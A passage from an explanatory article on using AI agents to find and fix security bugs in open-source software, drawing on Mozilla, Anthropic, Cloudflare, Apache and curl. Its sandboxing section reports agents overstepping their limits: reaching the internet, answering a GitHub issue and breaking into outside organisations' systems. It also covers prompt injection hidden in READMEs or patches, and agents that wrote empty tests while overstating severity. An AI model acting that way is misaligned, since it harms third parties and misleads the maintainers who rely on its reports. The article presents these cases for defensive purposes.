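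Outsiders add to the duplicates. Mozilla saw a sharp rise in outside reports in early 2026, and that year it changed its bug bounty to put more weight on novelty, partly because of the growing number of AI-assisted reports. Other companies scan Firefox too. OpenAI said in November that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the browser and that it had sent Mozilla suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). When several groups point similar models at the same code, some will find the same bugs.

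### From a confirmed bug to a fix

Each new bug then needs an entry in a private tracker to hold the test case, the discussion and the patch, or it can get lost in somebody's inbox. The entry has to be private because a working test case could help an attacker exploit the bug before users have the fix. The bucket of findings needs the same protection. Braun and Kerschbaumer say Mozilla keeps fixed security bugs restricted until most users have received the update.

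A private tracker can't hide the fix itself, though. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla adds fixes to Firefox's public source code before it ships them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. That disguise now offers little protection. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, took under two days to turn published fixes into working attacks on the Firefox version that people were still using. Its attacks on the newest versions also relied on a second flaw that wasn't public.

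Mozilla now holds back regression tests until the fix has shipped, according to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on a post by Holley. A regression test checks that an old bug hasn't come back, so it can also show others how to trigger it.

Triage puts the entries in order and assigns each bug to someone. Severity ratings are of limited use for ordering when many bugs share the same rating. Mozilla, for example, rated two thirds of the 271 bugs high, and it also fixes moderate and low bugs, partly as an extra layer of defence. A project in this position needs a second way to sort, such as putting bugs that any visitor can trigger ahead of those that an attacker can use only after exploiting another bug.

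Next, the bug goes to an engineer who knows that part of the code. If it goes to the wrong person, it may sit untouched for weeks. The test proves that the program fails, but the crash can be far from the mistake that causes it, as it is in the image library. Anthropic's researchers tried to shorten this step by sending a description of the bug and a proposed patch with their first report. The engineer also needs a way to tell whoever runs the harness when a report is bad.

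A finished patch can still fail in testing because it stops one test case without removing the underlying mistake, or because it breaks something else. At Mozilla, some people reviewed patches or tested fixes, and others managed the release process for each bug.

### Getting the fixes out

A patch can also be delayed after it passes every test. Firefox used to have a major release every four weeks, with one scheduled minor or "dot" release in between. Donal Meehan of Mozilla's release management team wrote that finished fixes sometimes waited weeks to ship. In *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, he announced a slot for a dot release in each of the three weeks between major releases. He gave speed and predictability as the reasons and didn't mention AI.

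Mozilla sped up its releases again on 1 September with Firefox 155, the first version on a two-week cycle for major releases. Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) mentions that some earlier versions had needed several dot releases, as many as six for Firefox 152. TechSpot reported that Ledru called the new cycle an "experiment" for now. Support questions rise by about 30% in the first ten days after a typical release, and Mozilla told its volunteer contributors that burnout was a real risk when the quiet periods got shorter.

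Antipov describes another change that Holley has proposed. Because attackers usually need a second bug to escape the sandbox, Mozilla plans to time its fixes so that the risky periods for the two kinds of bug don't overlap. A published fix would then reveal only half of what an attacker needs. Mozilla hasn't set a date for the change and doesn't want it to slow down repairs.

The number of fixes has stayed high since the spring. Antipov reports that Mozilla has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025. eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) covers the 13 October release. Firefox 159 followed two weeks later with 167 security patches, according to Arghire's *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

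These two figures aren't comparable with the 43 CVEs for Firefox 150, because those date from before Mozilla stopped bundling bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer say that Mozilla stopped because the CVE numbering rules might change. Separate advisories make it easier to look up a single bug, but they don't show what AI contributed. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) credits many bugs simply to "Mozilla", which could mean a model, a fuzzer or a person.

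### What another project can reuse

Mozilla's engineers think that other projects may be able to reuse a harness, but call a pipeline "inherently project-specific".

They give no evidence for the first half, since they describe using their harness only on Firefox. Carlini's work supports it better, because it used nearly the same short prompt to find bugs in Linux and in the publishing system Ghost. But the harness isn't completely portable, since the tools Mozilla has published are made to run Firefox. Another project could keep the loop, the prompt and the code that starts jobs, but would have to replace the part that runs the program and recognises a failure.

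The engineers support the second half from their own experience, saying that building the pipeline took "significant iteration" with the people fixing the bugs. This is one team's account, but it's plausible. A pipeline has to be built around details that differ between projects, such as where private reports are kept, who understands the network code and when the next release goes out.

### Changing the model

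The engineers also say that swapping in a different model is "trivial" once a pipeline is in place. This is plausible because the model doesn't make the final decision on whether a bug is real. Even if Mozilla uses a model it knows little about, the sanitizer build will still reject any test that doesn't make Firefox fail.

There is some evidence that Mozilla works this way. It kept the same system when it moved from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and it found some of the bugs it fixed in April by running other models in that system. Antipov adds that the Firefox team has used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI since February. None of this shows how much work each switch took, and "trivial" may be an overstatement, because a prompt tuned for one model can work badly with another and some models refuse certain security tasks.

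A small project can switch models more easily if it keeps the model's name and settings in one place and saves test cases as ordinary files. Maintainers should record which model scanned which file so they know what to rescan when a better model comes out. After a switch, it makes sense to go back to watching a single run, preferably on an old bug that the previous model could reproduce.

Mozilla's engineers also claim that a better model improves finding, proving and explaining bugs at the same time. With older tools, these were separate jobs. A better fuzzer found more crashes, but an engineer still had to work out what each one meant. In Mozilla's harness, a model reads the code, writes the test and describes the bug, so an upgrade affects all three tasks.

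The engineers base this claim only on "our experience" and give no figures for how often each model's tests worked or how quickly people understood its reports. A project could check the claim by running two models on the same files and comparing the number of confirmed bugs, the attempts per working test and the time a maintainer needed to understand each report.

Even if the claim is right, a new model doesn't give a project more people to review patches. Clearer reports save reviewers some time, but a jump in the number of bugs can easily take up more time than they save. A project should expect a busy period when it first scans its code with a much better model.

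### Scanning changes as they land

In May, Mozilla was scanning files and functions. Its engineers planned to add scanning to their continuous integration system, which automatically builds and tests Firefox whenever a developer changes the code. An agent would examine each patch as it landed. They expected this to work at least as well as scanning files. Their only stated reason was that models are flexible about the form in which they get context, and they did not report testing the approach.

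Checking each patch should also work because the agent has much less code to search than in a whole browser. The developer still remembers why they wrote the patch, and a bug caught the same day hasn't reached most users. The agent can also run its test on the program before and after the patch. If the test fails only on the newer version, the patch introduced or exposed the bug; if it fails on both, the bug is older.

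However, this kind of scanning would probably have missed the 15- and 20-year-old bugs, since that code may go unchanged for years. A patch can also be harmless by itself but dangerous because of code elsewhere. For example, raising the limit on an image's width from 10,000 to 100,000 changes a single number, but it could expose the overflow in new_image. An agent that saw only the changed line would have no reason to flag it. Scanning changes is therefore best as a supplement to scanning files, which a project can repeat whenever it gets a better model.

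The logs of an open-source project's integration system are often public, so the agent has to send its findings somewhere private. Patches may also come from strangers, who could hide instructions to the agent in a comment. An agent that reads strangers' patches shouldn't have access to passwords or be able to publish anything.

It isn't clear how far Mozilla has got with its plan to scan patches. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026), from July, has one paragraph on the AI pipeline and doesn't mention scanning patches. Nor does Braun and Kerschbaumer's newsletter of 2 November, which says that Firefox staff spoke about AI-assisted detection at a research seminar in July. The abstract of Ledru's talk, on the Pass the SALT site, is no more specific. The best sign that work has begun is Antipov's report that Mozilla's developers also check new code changes for new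 defects, but it doesn't say when they started, how many changes they check or whether a model does the checking. Mozilla has probably begun, but it has published no results that another project could learn from.

### Ten files and two maintainers

Mozilla needs most of its pipeline because Firefox is huge. A project with ten source files can scan them all without ranking them first, one after another on a single computer, and repeat the runs on those that handle outside data. Instead of a fleet of virtual machines and a cloud bucket, it can use one disposable container, rebuilt before each run, and a private folder for the results.

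The maintainers can remove duplicates by hand, fixing one bug and then rerunning the other tests. They can do without a formal severity scale if they agree on which bugs are urgent. Assigning work takes only one conversation, but without it each may assume that the other is dealing with a bug. Instead of using continuous integration, they can ask an agent shortly before each release to check everything that has changed since the last one.

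The maintainers still have to run the agent in a container, because it runs code that it wrote itself, and they still need a failing test for every finding. They also need a private place for open bugs, and they should check new findings against reports they already have. One of them has to understand the cause of each bug before accepting a patch, and ideally the other reviews the patch. They should keep the test so that they notice if the bug returns, and publish a new version that tells users to update. They have no other team to handle a large number of reports, so they are better off dealing with the results from one file before scanning the next.

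A small project may do better than Mozilla at the final stage. A browser needs several days of testing before a release, but the maintainers of a small library can often prepare the fix in private, then publish the code and the new version within the same hour. That gives an attacker almost no time to study the fix before users can install it, although some users may take months to install it.

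## Starting without Mozilla's test systems

Mozilla's fuzzing systems already let it build Firefox the same way every time, open a test page in it, recognise a crash and discard the machine afterwards. A project without such systems needs its own version of each step. The steps are much simpler for a small program, and many maintainers can already do some of them.

### The minimum equipment

The build has to be repeatable, so that a test that fails today also fails tomorrow. Projects usually do this with a container, an isolated environment that one text file describes in full, from the operating system and compiler to the build commands. A project that tests its code automatically already has most of these commands written down. The file should name exact versions of everything. *Using LLMs to secure source code*, a guide from Anthropic (Yan and Dattani, 2026), describes a scan that reported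 a vulnerability only because the agent had downloaded an older version of a library than the team used. An engineer caught the mistake by reading the log.

The agent also needs one command that runs one test. For an image library, this can be a ten-line program that opens a file and decodes it. Many libraries come with an example program that can be used for this.

The maintainer next needs a check that tells failure from success, and it's easy to get slightly wrong. When AddressSanitizer stops a program, the program normally exits with status code 1. Many programs also exit with 1 when they correctly reject a damaged file, so a check based only on this code would count every rejected image as a vulnerability. The maintainer can set AddressSanitizer to use another code, such as 99, and accept only that as a memory error. It's worth testing the check by hand on a good image, a damaged image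 and a tiny program with a deliberate memory error before any agent uses it.

Finally, all of this has to run on an isolated machine. The container provides some isolation, but by default it can usually reach the internet, and an agent's machine shouldn't be able to.

Some software is hard to run in a container. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), security engineer Niels Provos describes having this problem with the operating system OpenBSD. He was looking for a known bug in networking code that he had added to OpenBSD in 1998. His agents couldn't start OpenBSD inside their container, so they found the bug by reading the code and reported it without a test. Provos next had Claude Opus 4.6 test the suspicious function in isolation. This took seconds and showed that the trigger was a window two sequence numbers wide, out of 4.3 billion. He then had the model build a test for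 a complete virtual machine, where OpenBSD crashed.

Provos's tool now starts with one function, moves to several components if it has to, and leaves the whole system for last. A small project can work in the same order, but a crash in a single function is only a lead until a file or other outside input also causes it.

Yan and Dattani say a project can also begin without running anything, by having a model read the code and setting aside more time to verify the results. Several teams, including Anthropic's own, have found this effective. But a volunteer has little time for that, so would probably do better to spend the first weekend getting the build and the check to work.

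### Anthropic's reference harness

The guide comes with the Defending Code Reference Harness, free software that Anthropic published in mid-2026. One part of the software is a set of "skills", files of written instructions that Claude Code loads for a particular job. A maintainer uses these interactively, reading the results and correcting the agent as it works. The other part is a demonstration harness that scans without supervision.

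Both follow the same six steps. The first two are preparation, which a project does once and revisits when the software changes. The other four repeat with every scan.

| Step | What the agents do | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Draft it from the code, documents and old bugs, then interview someone who knows the project | threat-model |
| Isolated machine | Nothing yet; a script prepares the machine | none |
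| Discovery | Divide the code into areas and search them in parallel | vuln-scan |
| Verification | Try to refute each finding, and vote | triage |
| Triage | Merge duplicates and rank what is left | triage |
| Patching | Write a fix for each finding, which another agent reviews | patch |

A further skill, quickstart, takes a new user through the process on a practice program.

Separate agents handle discovery and verification because Anthropic found that agents asked to do both threw away real bugs. The verifying agent gets the code and the finding, but not the first agent's reasoning, which might persuade it. It is told to assume the finding is false and look for the reason. Yan and Dattani write that adding such an agent roughly halved the share of findings that nobody could exploit, and that requiring it to build a working demonstration brought false positives close to zero. They are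 summarising what several teams told them and don't give the underlying figures.

A lone maintainer can try the interactive skills in an evening, since vuln-scan needs only the source code. However, it produces a list of suspected flaws, each of which still needs a test case. The unsupervised harness can supply the test cases because it builds and runs the program. It works from one fixed version of the code, in containers with an extra layer of protection called gVisor, and blocks all network traffic except to the model.

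By default, this harness looks for memory errors in C and C++. A skill called customize has Claude adapt it to other projects. Much of that work is routine, such as replacing the build commands, but the maintainer still has to decide what will count as proof of a flaw in place of a crash.

Yan (2026), in a talk also called *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code*, gives an invented example of a Python web service that looks up customers' orders. The service, its database and its cache each run in a container. The agent runs outside all three and can only send web requests, as an attacker would. One agent finds that the service pastes the order number straight into a database command. A second agent, given only the suspicious line, sends a specially written request and gets customers' personal data. The leaked data proves the flaw is real, without the use of AddressSanitizer.

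The main drawback is that Anthropic doesn't maintain the harness. A notice in the repository says this and that it takes no contributions, as a commenter pointed out in *Anthropic's open-source framework for AI-powered vulnerability discovery*, a forum discussion that binyu opened. Another commenter took the harness to be a free trial of the idea behind the company's paid scanner. A project that adopts the harness should keep its own copy and expect to repair it when Claude Code changes. This should take little work for the skills, which are mostly plain text, and more for the unsupervised part.

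### How Cloudflare built its own

*Build your own vulnerability harness* (Jones, Godoi and Bourzikas, 2026) describes how Cloudflare, a company that runs network services for websites, started smaller, with a single skill of about 450 lines. Cloudflare ran it on one repository and adjusted it until it found real bugs. The skill had some agents map the code, others attack it and others try to disprove the results.

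The skill worked, but a single run found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, and mostly the simpler ones. After about an hour, the agent ran out of working memory and lost track of what it had found. If it crashed, the engineers had to start again. So they gave each step its own agent and saved every result in a database as it arrived. In about six weeks, they had a harness that covered 128 repositories.

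Most small projects don't need that harness. Jones and colleagues advise starting with the skill and adding a part only when the lack of it slows the work down. Their minimum setup has three stages (mapping the code, hunting for flaws and validating the findings), a database, and a validator that can't report findings of its own. They published a tidied version of their original skill for maintainers to start from.

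Some of Mozilla's experience is reassuring for a project with no security tools. Mozilla connected Semgrep, which searches code for known bad patterns, but the hunting agents never used it in a month. Giving the agents a place to compile and crash programs improved quality more than anything else. The agents could also write down what they lacked, and did so more than 25,000 times. One asked for a virtual machine running the FreeBSD operating system to finish testing a bug. A maintainer can collect such requests with one line in the prompt and a text file.

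The number of findings is less reassuring. For a typical repository of 30,000 lines, Jones and colleagues describe about 100 findings in three to four hours, which amount to about 80 separate bugs. Two volunteers could spend most of a year working through them.

### OpenAnt

OpenAnt, a free tool from the security company Knostic, is a complete program, so projects have less to build. It works on Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Go, C, C++, Ruby and PHP. It first uses ordinary software to list every function and trace which ones outside input can reach. A model then examines only those.

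Korda and Evron (2026) ran OpenAnt on eight well-known projects. The table shows how many functions or findings were left after each stage, for three of the projects and for all eight.

| What was left | OpenSSL (C) | Flowise (JavaScript) | paperless-ngx (Python) | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 15,232 | 3,564 | 1,065 | 64,132 |
| Reachable from outside | 390 | 303 | 179 | 2,281 |
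| Exposed | 49 | 160 | 47 | 586 |
| Flagged | 28 | 129 | 19 | 376 |
| Survived a simulated attack | 3 | 85 | 11 | 190 |
| Reproduced | 1 | 64 | 9 | 144 |

In the simulated attack, a model must explain step by step how it would exploit the finding. According to Knostic's *Introducing OpenAnt*, a model asked only whether it can exploit a piece of code will answer yes in almost every case, usually by assuming that it already has a password or access to the server. OpenAnt therefore instructs the model to act as a remote attacker who has neither and who must harm someone else. In the last stage, a model writes a test and runs it in a container.

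Fewer than 144 of the 190 findings may have been right, although Korda and Evron treat the 144 that were reproduced as a lower bound. A model wrote each test and the environment it ran in, and Knostic admits that a test can technically confirm a vulnerability and still be badly designed, especially in C. A crash in an unmodified build of Firefox is stronger evidence than such a test.

OpenAnt suits web applications best. It looks for outside input that reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database command or a file path, and Flowise, a web-based tool for building AI workflows, had many places where this happened. C libraries are harder, because large C functions can exceed what the model can read at once and because OpenAnt rejects attacks that work only for someone running the program on their own computer. For an image library, that rule could exclude the most important attack, a malicious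 file from a stranger that the victim opens on their own computer, so the maintainer should check that it doesn't. OpenAnt also deletes its tests after running them, so anyone who wants to keep one has to change that.

### Is it easier to write one yourself?

Thomas Ptacek argued in the forum discussion that harnesses are now "shop jigs". A jig holds a piece of wood in place for a particular cut, and most woodworkers make their own instead of buying them. He advises looking at Anthropic's harness for ideas and then having an AI model write one that fits the way you work.

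There is good evidence that a harness has become easy to write. Cloudflare first described its eight-stage design on 18 May 2026, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare Vulnerability Discovery Harness*. Ecosyste.ms' *audit* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of open-source software, shows that a developer called evilsocket opened a repository for a free eight-stage version the same day. Someone replying to Ptacek objected that most people could build a harness but don't care to. That person had spent months refining a set-up before a new Claude feature made it obsolete, which is an argument for keeping a home-made harness small.

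An agent can write the harness for a maintainer with no security training, but the maintainer may not notice when the harness gives wrong answers. Jones and colleagues found that an error message from the model's provider could look like a finished task, so their harness recorded an empty run as a success. Their agents also wrote tests that proved nothing. For example, one agent showed that a function for running commands runs commands, and called this critical. Provos, who has a doctorate in computer science and long experience in security, had to step in when a test machine with too little memory hid a real bug.

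Others say outright that an expert is still necessary. One commenter in the forum discussion warned that the harness's suggestions could be harmful if the preparation was poor. Tenable, a security software company, says the scarce resource is the person who writes the threat model and judges which findings are real. Tenable has a commercial interest in this view, but Cloudflare's and Provos's difficulties also suggest that an expert is needed.

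A lack of security expertise matters less for memory errors. AddressSanitizer detects whether the program failed, and the maintainer can test the whole set-up on an old bug, neither of which takes much security knowledge. Someone who can write a build script can run this kind of harness, and should start from Cloudflare's or Anthropic's skills, which contain some of the expertise they lack. For permissions and other logic errors, somebody has to define what an attacker must not be able to do. An untrained maintainer who makes a mistake here will get false findings stated with confidence, or an empty list, and may not be able to tell that anything is wrong.

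A maintainer knows better than any outside expert what the software is for and how people use it. The security chief of one company told Yan and Dattani that the AI model had "good context of the code, but not good context of us". A maintainer can supply that missing context with a threat model.

### Threat models

A threat model describes what a project trusts, what it defends against and what is out of scope. Without one, an AI model may report that an attacker could edit a configuration file when only the administrator can, or mistake a public service for an internal one and miss a real vulnerability.

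A working test case doesn't solve this. Yan and Dattani describe a team with a false positive rate of 40%, even though its tests did exploit the bugs. The developers rejected those findings because the bugs fell outside what the project defends against. Another team reported that 90% of findings were exploitable where the threat model was well defined. Neither figure comes from a controlled comparison.

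The largest trial so far took place at the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, each run by its own committee. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how its security team invited the committees to write threat models, and 75 committees signed up with more than 180 repositories. Each threat model described the project's important parts, the boundaries that have to hold, and the decisions its committee considered settled, including what the project trusts completely and what it leaves to whoever runs the software. The security team checked every threat model against the code.

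Apache then scanned 230 repositories over three days in August 2026 with Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model, using a harness from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Scans against a reviewed threat model cost about one-fifth less than scans without one, because Mythos did less work rediscovering decisions the project had already written down.

Apache doesn't explain how it worked out the saving, which also leaves out the time that 75 committees and the security team put in. For a small project, a fifth off the bill would hardly justify writing a threat model, but having fewer irrelevant findings to read might. Apache's staff say that the threat models spared maintainers out-of-scope findings and that false positives were low, but they give no numbers for either. Their reports also order findings by how much they matter in real use because, they say, a volunteer shouldn't start with a serious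 bug in code that nobody reaches.

A small project can have a model write the first draft from the code, the documentation and past security fixes. The model can then interview a maintainer about what could go wrong and what already prevents it. Past fixes are also useful on their own. One team in Yan and Dattani's guide checked hundreds of them to see whether each was complete and whether the same mistake remained elsewhere, and found three exploitable bugs in an hour.

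### One page for an image library

Take the invented image library from earlier, in which a large picture made the size calculation in new_image wrap around. Its threat model could fit on a page:

| Heading | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The library reads PNG and BMP files, gives the pixels to the program that called it, and can save them in another format. |
| Attacker | A stranger who gets someone to open an image. The stranger controls every byte of the file and nothing else. |
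| Trusted | The calling program, the options it sets and the memory it supplies. |
| Promise | Whatever is in the file, the library decodes it or returns an error. It never reads or writes outside its own memory, and never reserves more than 256 MB unless the calling program allows it. |
| Vulnerabilities | Anything that breaks the promise. Also, leftover data from memory that shows up in the picture, or a file under 1 MB that takes more than ten seconds to decode. |
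| Ordinary bugs | Wrong colours. Crashes after the calling program passes a negative size. Anything in the example programs. |
| Where to look | png.c, bmp.c, new_image, and every other place that multiplies sizes from a file. |
| Proof | An image that makes an unmodified AddressSanitizer build report a memory error, breaks the memory or time limit, or puts leftover data in the picture. |

The line about what the library trusts affects the results most. It tells the agent not to call internal functions with impossible values. It doesn't rule out the crash in export.c, because a malicious file triggered it.

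The line also has to be true. If popular websites let visitors type in a size and pass it to the library unchecked, strangers control that number too, and the page would lead the agent to ignore a real vulnerability. Apache had a security team to catch such mistakes. A small project could show the page to someone who maintains a program that uses the library, since that person knows what the program passes in.

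Another project could reasonably pick limits other than 256 MB and ten seconds. Writing the limits down saves the maintainers from having the same argument over every report of a slow file.

### Cutting the agent off

An agent may run code that it wrote to break things, and it can also go beyond its task without bad intent. Yan and Dattani mention a team that told a model it had no network access when it did, and the model discovered that it could download from GitHub. Another team's agent answered a GitHub issue in the middle of a scan. Anthropic found three far worse cases from security tests in 2026, in which Claude broke into the real systems of outside organisations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but misconfigured environments had left it connected.

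Another danger is that strangers can hide instructions to the model in a README or a patch. In one benchmark, Anthropic found that such attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. An instruction in the prompt to stay offline therefore can't be relied on, and the machine itself has to block network access.

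Yan and Dattani recommend connecting the machine to the internet only during preparation. The maintainer downloads what the program needs, builds it, runs the existing tests, saves a snapshot and cuts the connection. Every scan starts from that snapshot. A small program on the maintainer's computer lets the machine send traffic to the model and blocks everything else.

The machine should hold no passwords or keys. The simplest way to ensure this is to copy in only the source code and never share the maintainer's home folder, which usually contains keys for GitHub and cloud services. Without them, the agent can't publish code, open issues or run up a cloud bill, even if somebody tricks it.

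Containers are enough for an agent that only reads code, but Yan and Dattani advise running the target program and its attacks in a virtual machine. Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so an attack that breaks out of one may reach the rest of the computer. Limits on memory and time also help contain runaway tests. OpenAnt allows each test 512 MB and two minutes, which would be too little to test some bugs, as Provos found with his own test machine.

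Maintainers can also run the agent on a rented machine. Anyone with a licence for GitHub's Copilot assistant can run the free scanning scripts from GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* in a codespace, a temporary computer in the cloud. This keeps the agent off the maintainer's laptop and avoids most of the set-up. But a codespace normally has internet access and a key to the repository it was opened from, so it doesn't fully isolate the agent.

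Before the first scan, the maintainer should log in to the agent's machine and check that attempts to open a website and to push a change to the project both fail.

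## Which models a project can use without restricted access

The agent also needs a model. Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that anyone who builds software could start with "a modern model". This holds even for projects without access to Mythos Preview, which few people could get, because public models had found serious bugs in Firefox before it arrived. But Mythos Preview had found most of the bugs the engineers had just fixed, and it's harder to tell how many bugs a project misses by using a public model.

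### What public models found in Firefox

The best evidence that a public model can find serious flaws is Anthropic's search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, and Ben Asher and colleagues point out that this equals almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in 2025.

The researchers started the model on the JavaScript engine because they could analyse it apart from the rest of the browser, and because it runs code from every website a user visits. They moved on to other parts later. Many projects have a similar piece, such as a file parser, that a maintainer can build and test by itself.

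A volunteer might not do as well as the researchers, who worked for the company that makes the model and had help from Mozilla's staff in working out which findings were worth reporting. But Mozilla also used Opus 4.6 for its own first search for sandbox escapes. Finding these bugs requires reasoning about several processes at once, and the engineers were impressed by how many the model found.

About 308 of Mozilla's April fixes came from Mythos Preview, counting the 271 in Firefox 150 and roughly 37 in other releases. About 37 came from running other models in the pipeline. The ratio is about eight to one, but that doesn't mean Mythos Preview is eight times better at finding bugs.

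An invented example shows why. A program has 100 bugs spread evenly over its files, and two models each find the same 80% of the bugs in any file they search. In March, a team runs the old model on a quarter of the files, finds 20 bugs and fixes them. In April, it runs the new model on every file and finds 60 bugs, all in the files the old model hadn't searched. The April count is 60 bugs for the new model and none for the old one, although the two models are equally good.

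Using the new model second can also make it look worse. If the team had already searched every file with the old model, even a much better model could have found only the bugs the old one missed. Both effects probably influenced the Firefox results. Opus 4.6 had already found some of the easier bugs by April, but Mozilla's own system was also growing.

### How much Mythos Preview added

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most thorough review of the public evidence. Epoch AI treats finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate skills.

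Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting security flaws. On Epoch AI's index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, it was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of three to thirteen months. One of those benchmarks, ExploitBench, has models attack known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. Mythos Preview scored 69% on it and the public model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 40%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a similar pattern, with the biggest improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps.

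A maintainer needs little of this skill, because a test case only has to make the program fail, which is usually much easier than taking control of it.

Epoch AI couldn't tell how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding vulnerabilities. Its count of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations that had used the model was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million of model use to Project Glasswing, and organisations that spent as much on an older model might have found many of the same bugs.

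CyberGym, the benchmark that led Anthropic to Firefox, doesn't settle the question either. Models receive descriptions of 1,507 old vulnerabilities and must produce an input that triggers each one, so the benchmark tests the proving half of Mozilla's loop but not the finding half. Top models also have little room left to improve on it. Epoch AI lists Opus 4.6 at 74%, and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, reached 83.8%. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the bug, and a model gets no credit for crashing the program through a different bug. When those crashes count, frontier models succeed more than 95% of the time.

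Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area was probably that it reported fewer false positives and judged severity better. That could help two volunteers more than a longer list of bugs would, because it saves them hours of checking. But a harness that requires a test case gives them part of that benefit with a weaker model.

More direct comparisons came out in November with a later version, Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested models on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, so Opus missed nearly twice as many. However, both models may have been trained on descriptions of these vulnerabilities, and Anthropic turned off Opus's safeguards for the test, which ordinary users can't do.

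Anthropic also cited an unnamed security firm, which said that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. Each of the remaining five in six had therefore been found by at least one other model.

Grinstead told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the "vulnerability discovery metrics" of Mythos 5.1 on Firefox, even though each round of scanning had left fewer and subtler bugs. He didn't say which metrics he meant, or whether the two campaigns were the same size. Still, a doubling after so many rounds is hard to explain unless the model improved. Carlini's poor results with older models on Linux also suggest that newer models are better at finding vulnerabilities.

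### What AI scans found in curl

curl is a free program and library for transferring data, and it runs in practically every phone, car and games console. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written more openly about AI scans than almost any other maintainer.

Before curl had any results from Mythos, it had mainly used the AI tools AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) estimates that these tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities that received CVEs. This strongly supports Mozilla's claim, since curl was already one of the most heavily tested C programs in the world.

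Anthropic offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. He signed a contract, but weeks passed without access, so he accepted someone else's offer to scan curl for him. The report, which arrived on 6 May, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed with only one, which it rated low severity. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found better bugs than earlier tools and called the hype "primarily marketing", though he said it might do better on other code.

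The scan is weaker evidence against Mythos Preview than it looks. According to the report's note on method, the model confirmed suspected flaws by rereading the source code, whereas Mozilla's harness would have required a failing test for each one. Earlier tools had also already found the easier bugs.

Curl soon turned out to have many more vulnerabilities. The June release fixed 18, including one that was 25 years old (Paganini, 2026, *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*). AISLE had found six of them. AISLE (2026) partly credits Stenberg's post for the wave of research that followed it. The next release fixed nine more. Stenberg then announced another 22 fixes for 14 October, including one for only the third flaw that the team had rated high since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

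Two weeks before the June release, Epoch AI took the single finding in May as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could find. The 49 vulnerabilities in those three releases make it more likely that one scan wasn't enough. But some of them may be in newer code, and Stenberg doesn't say which models most of the finders used.

In November, curl got a second large report from Anthropic, this time through OSS Scanner, its free service for scanning open-source projects with its strongest models (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares how curl's team judged the two reports.

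| Scan of curl | Reported as vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

All six confirmed vulnerabilities were low-severity. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg praises the quality of the November reports but says they classify bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The rate is low partly because curl has been raising its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. By then, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 from all sources.

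Most projects have had much less scrutiny than curl. A maintainer scanning one for the first time should expect results closer to curl's first few hundred fixes than to the single vulnerability Mythos found in curl.

### Who can use which models in December 2026

Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 in June and has updated it several times since. Each newer Mythos model also has a public version called Claude Fable. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

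The table gives the position in early December 2026, except for the row on OpenAI, which dates from June.

| Model | Who can use it | What happens to security work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | People and organisations that Anthropic has verified | Allowed, within limits |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone | The older Opus 4.8 answers high-risk requests |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Anyone | Safeguards may block it, less often for verified users |
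| OpenAI's models without cyber restrictions | Researchers and partners that OpenAI has vetted | Allowed |
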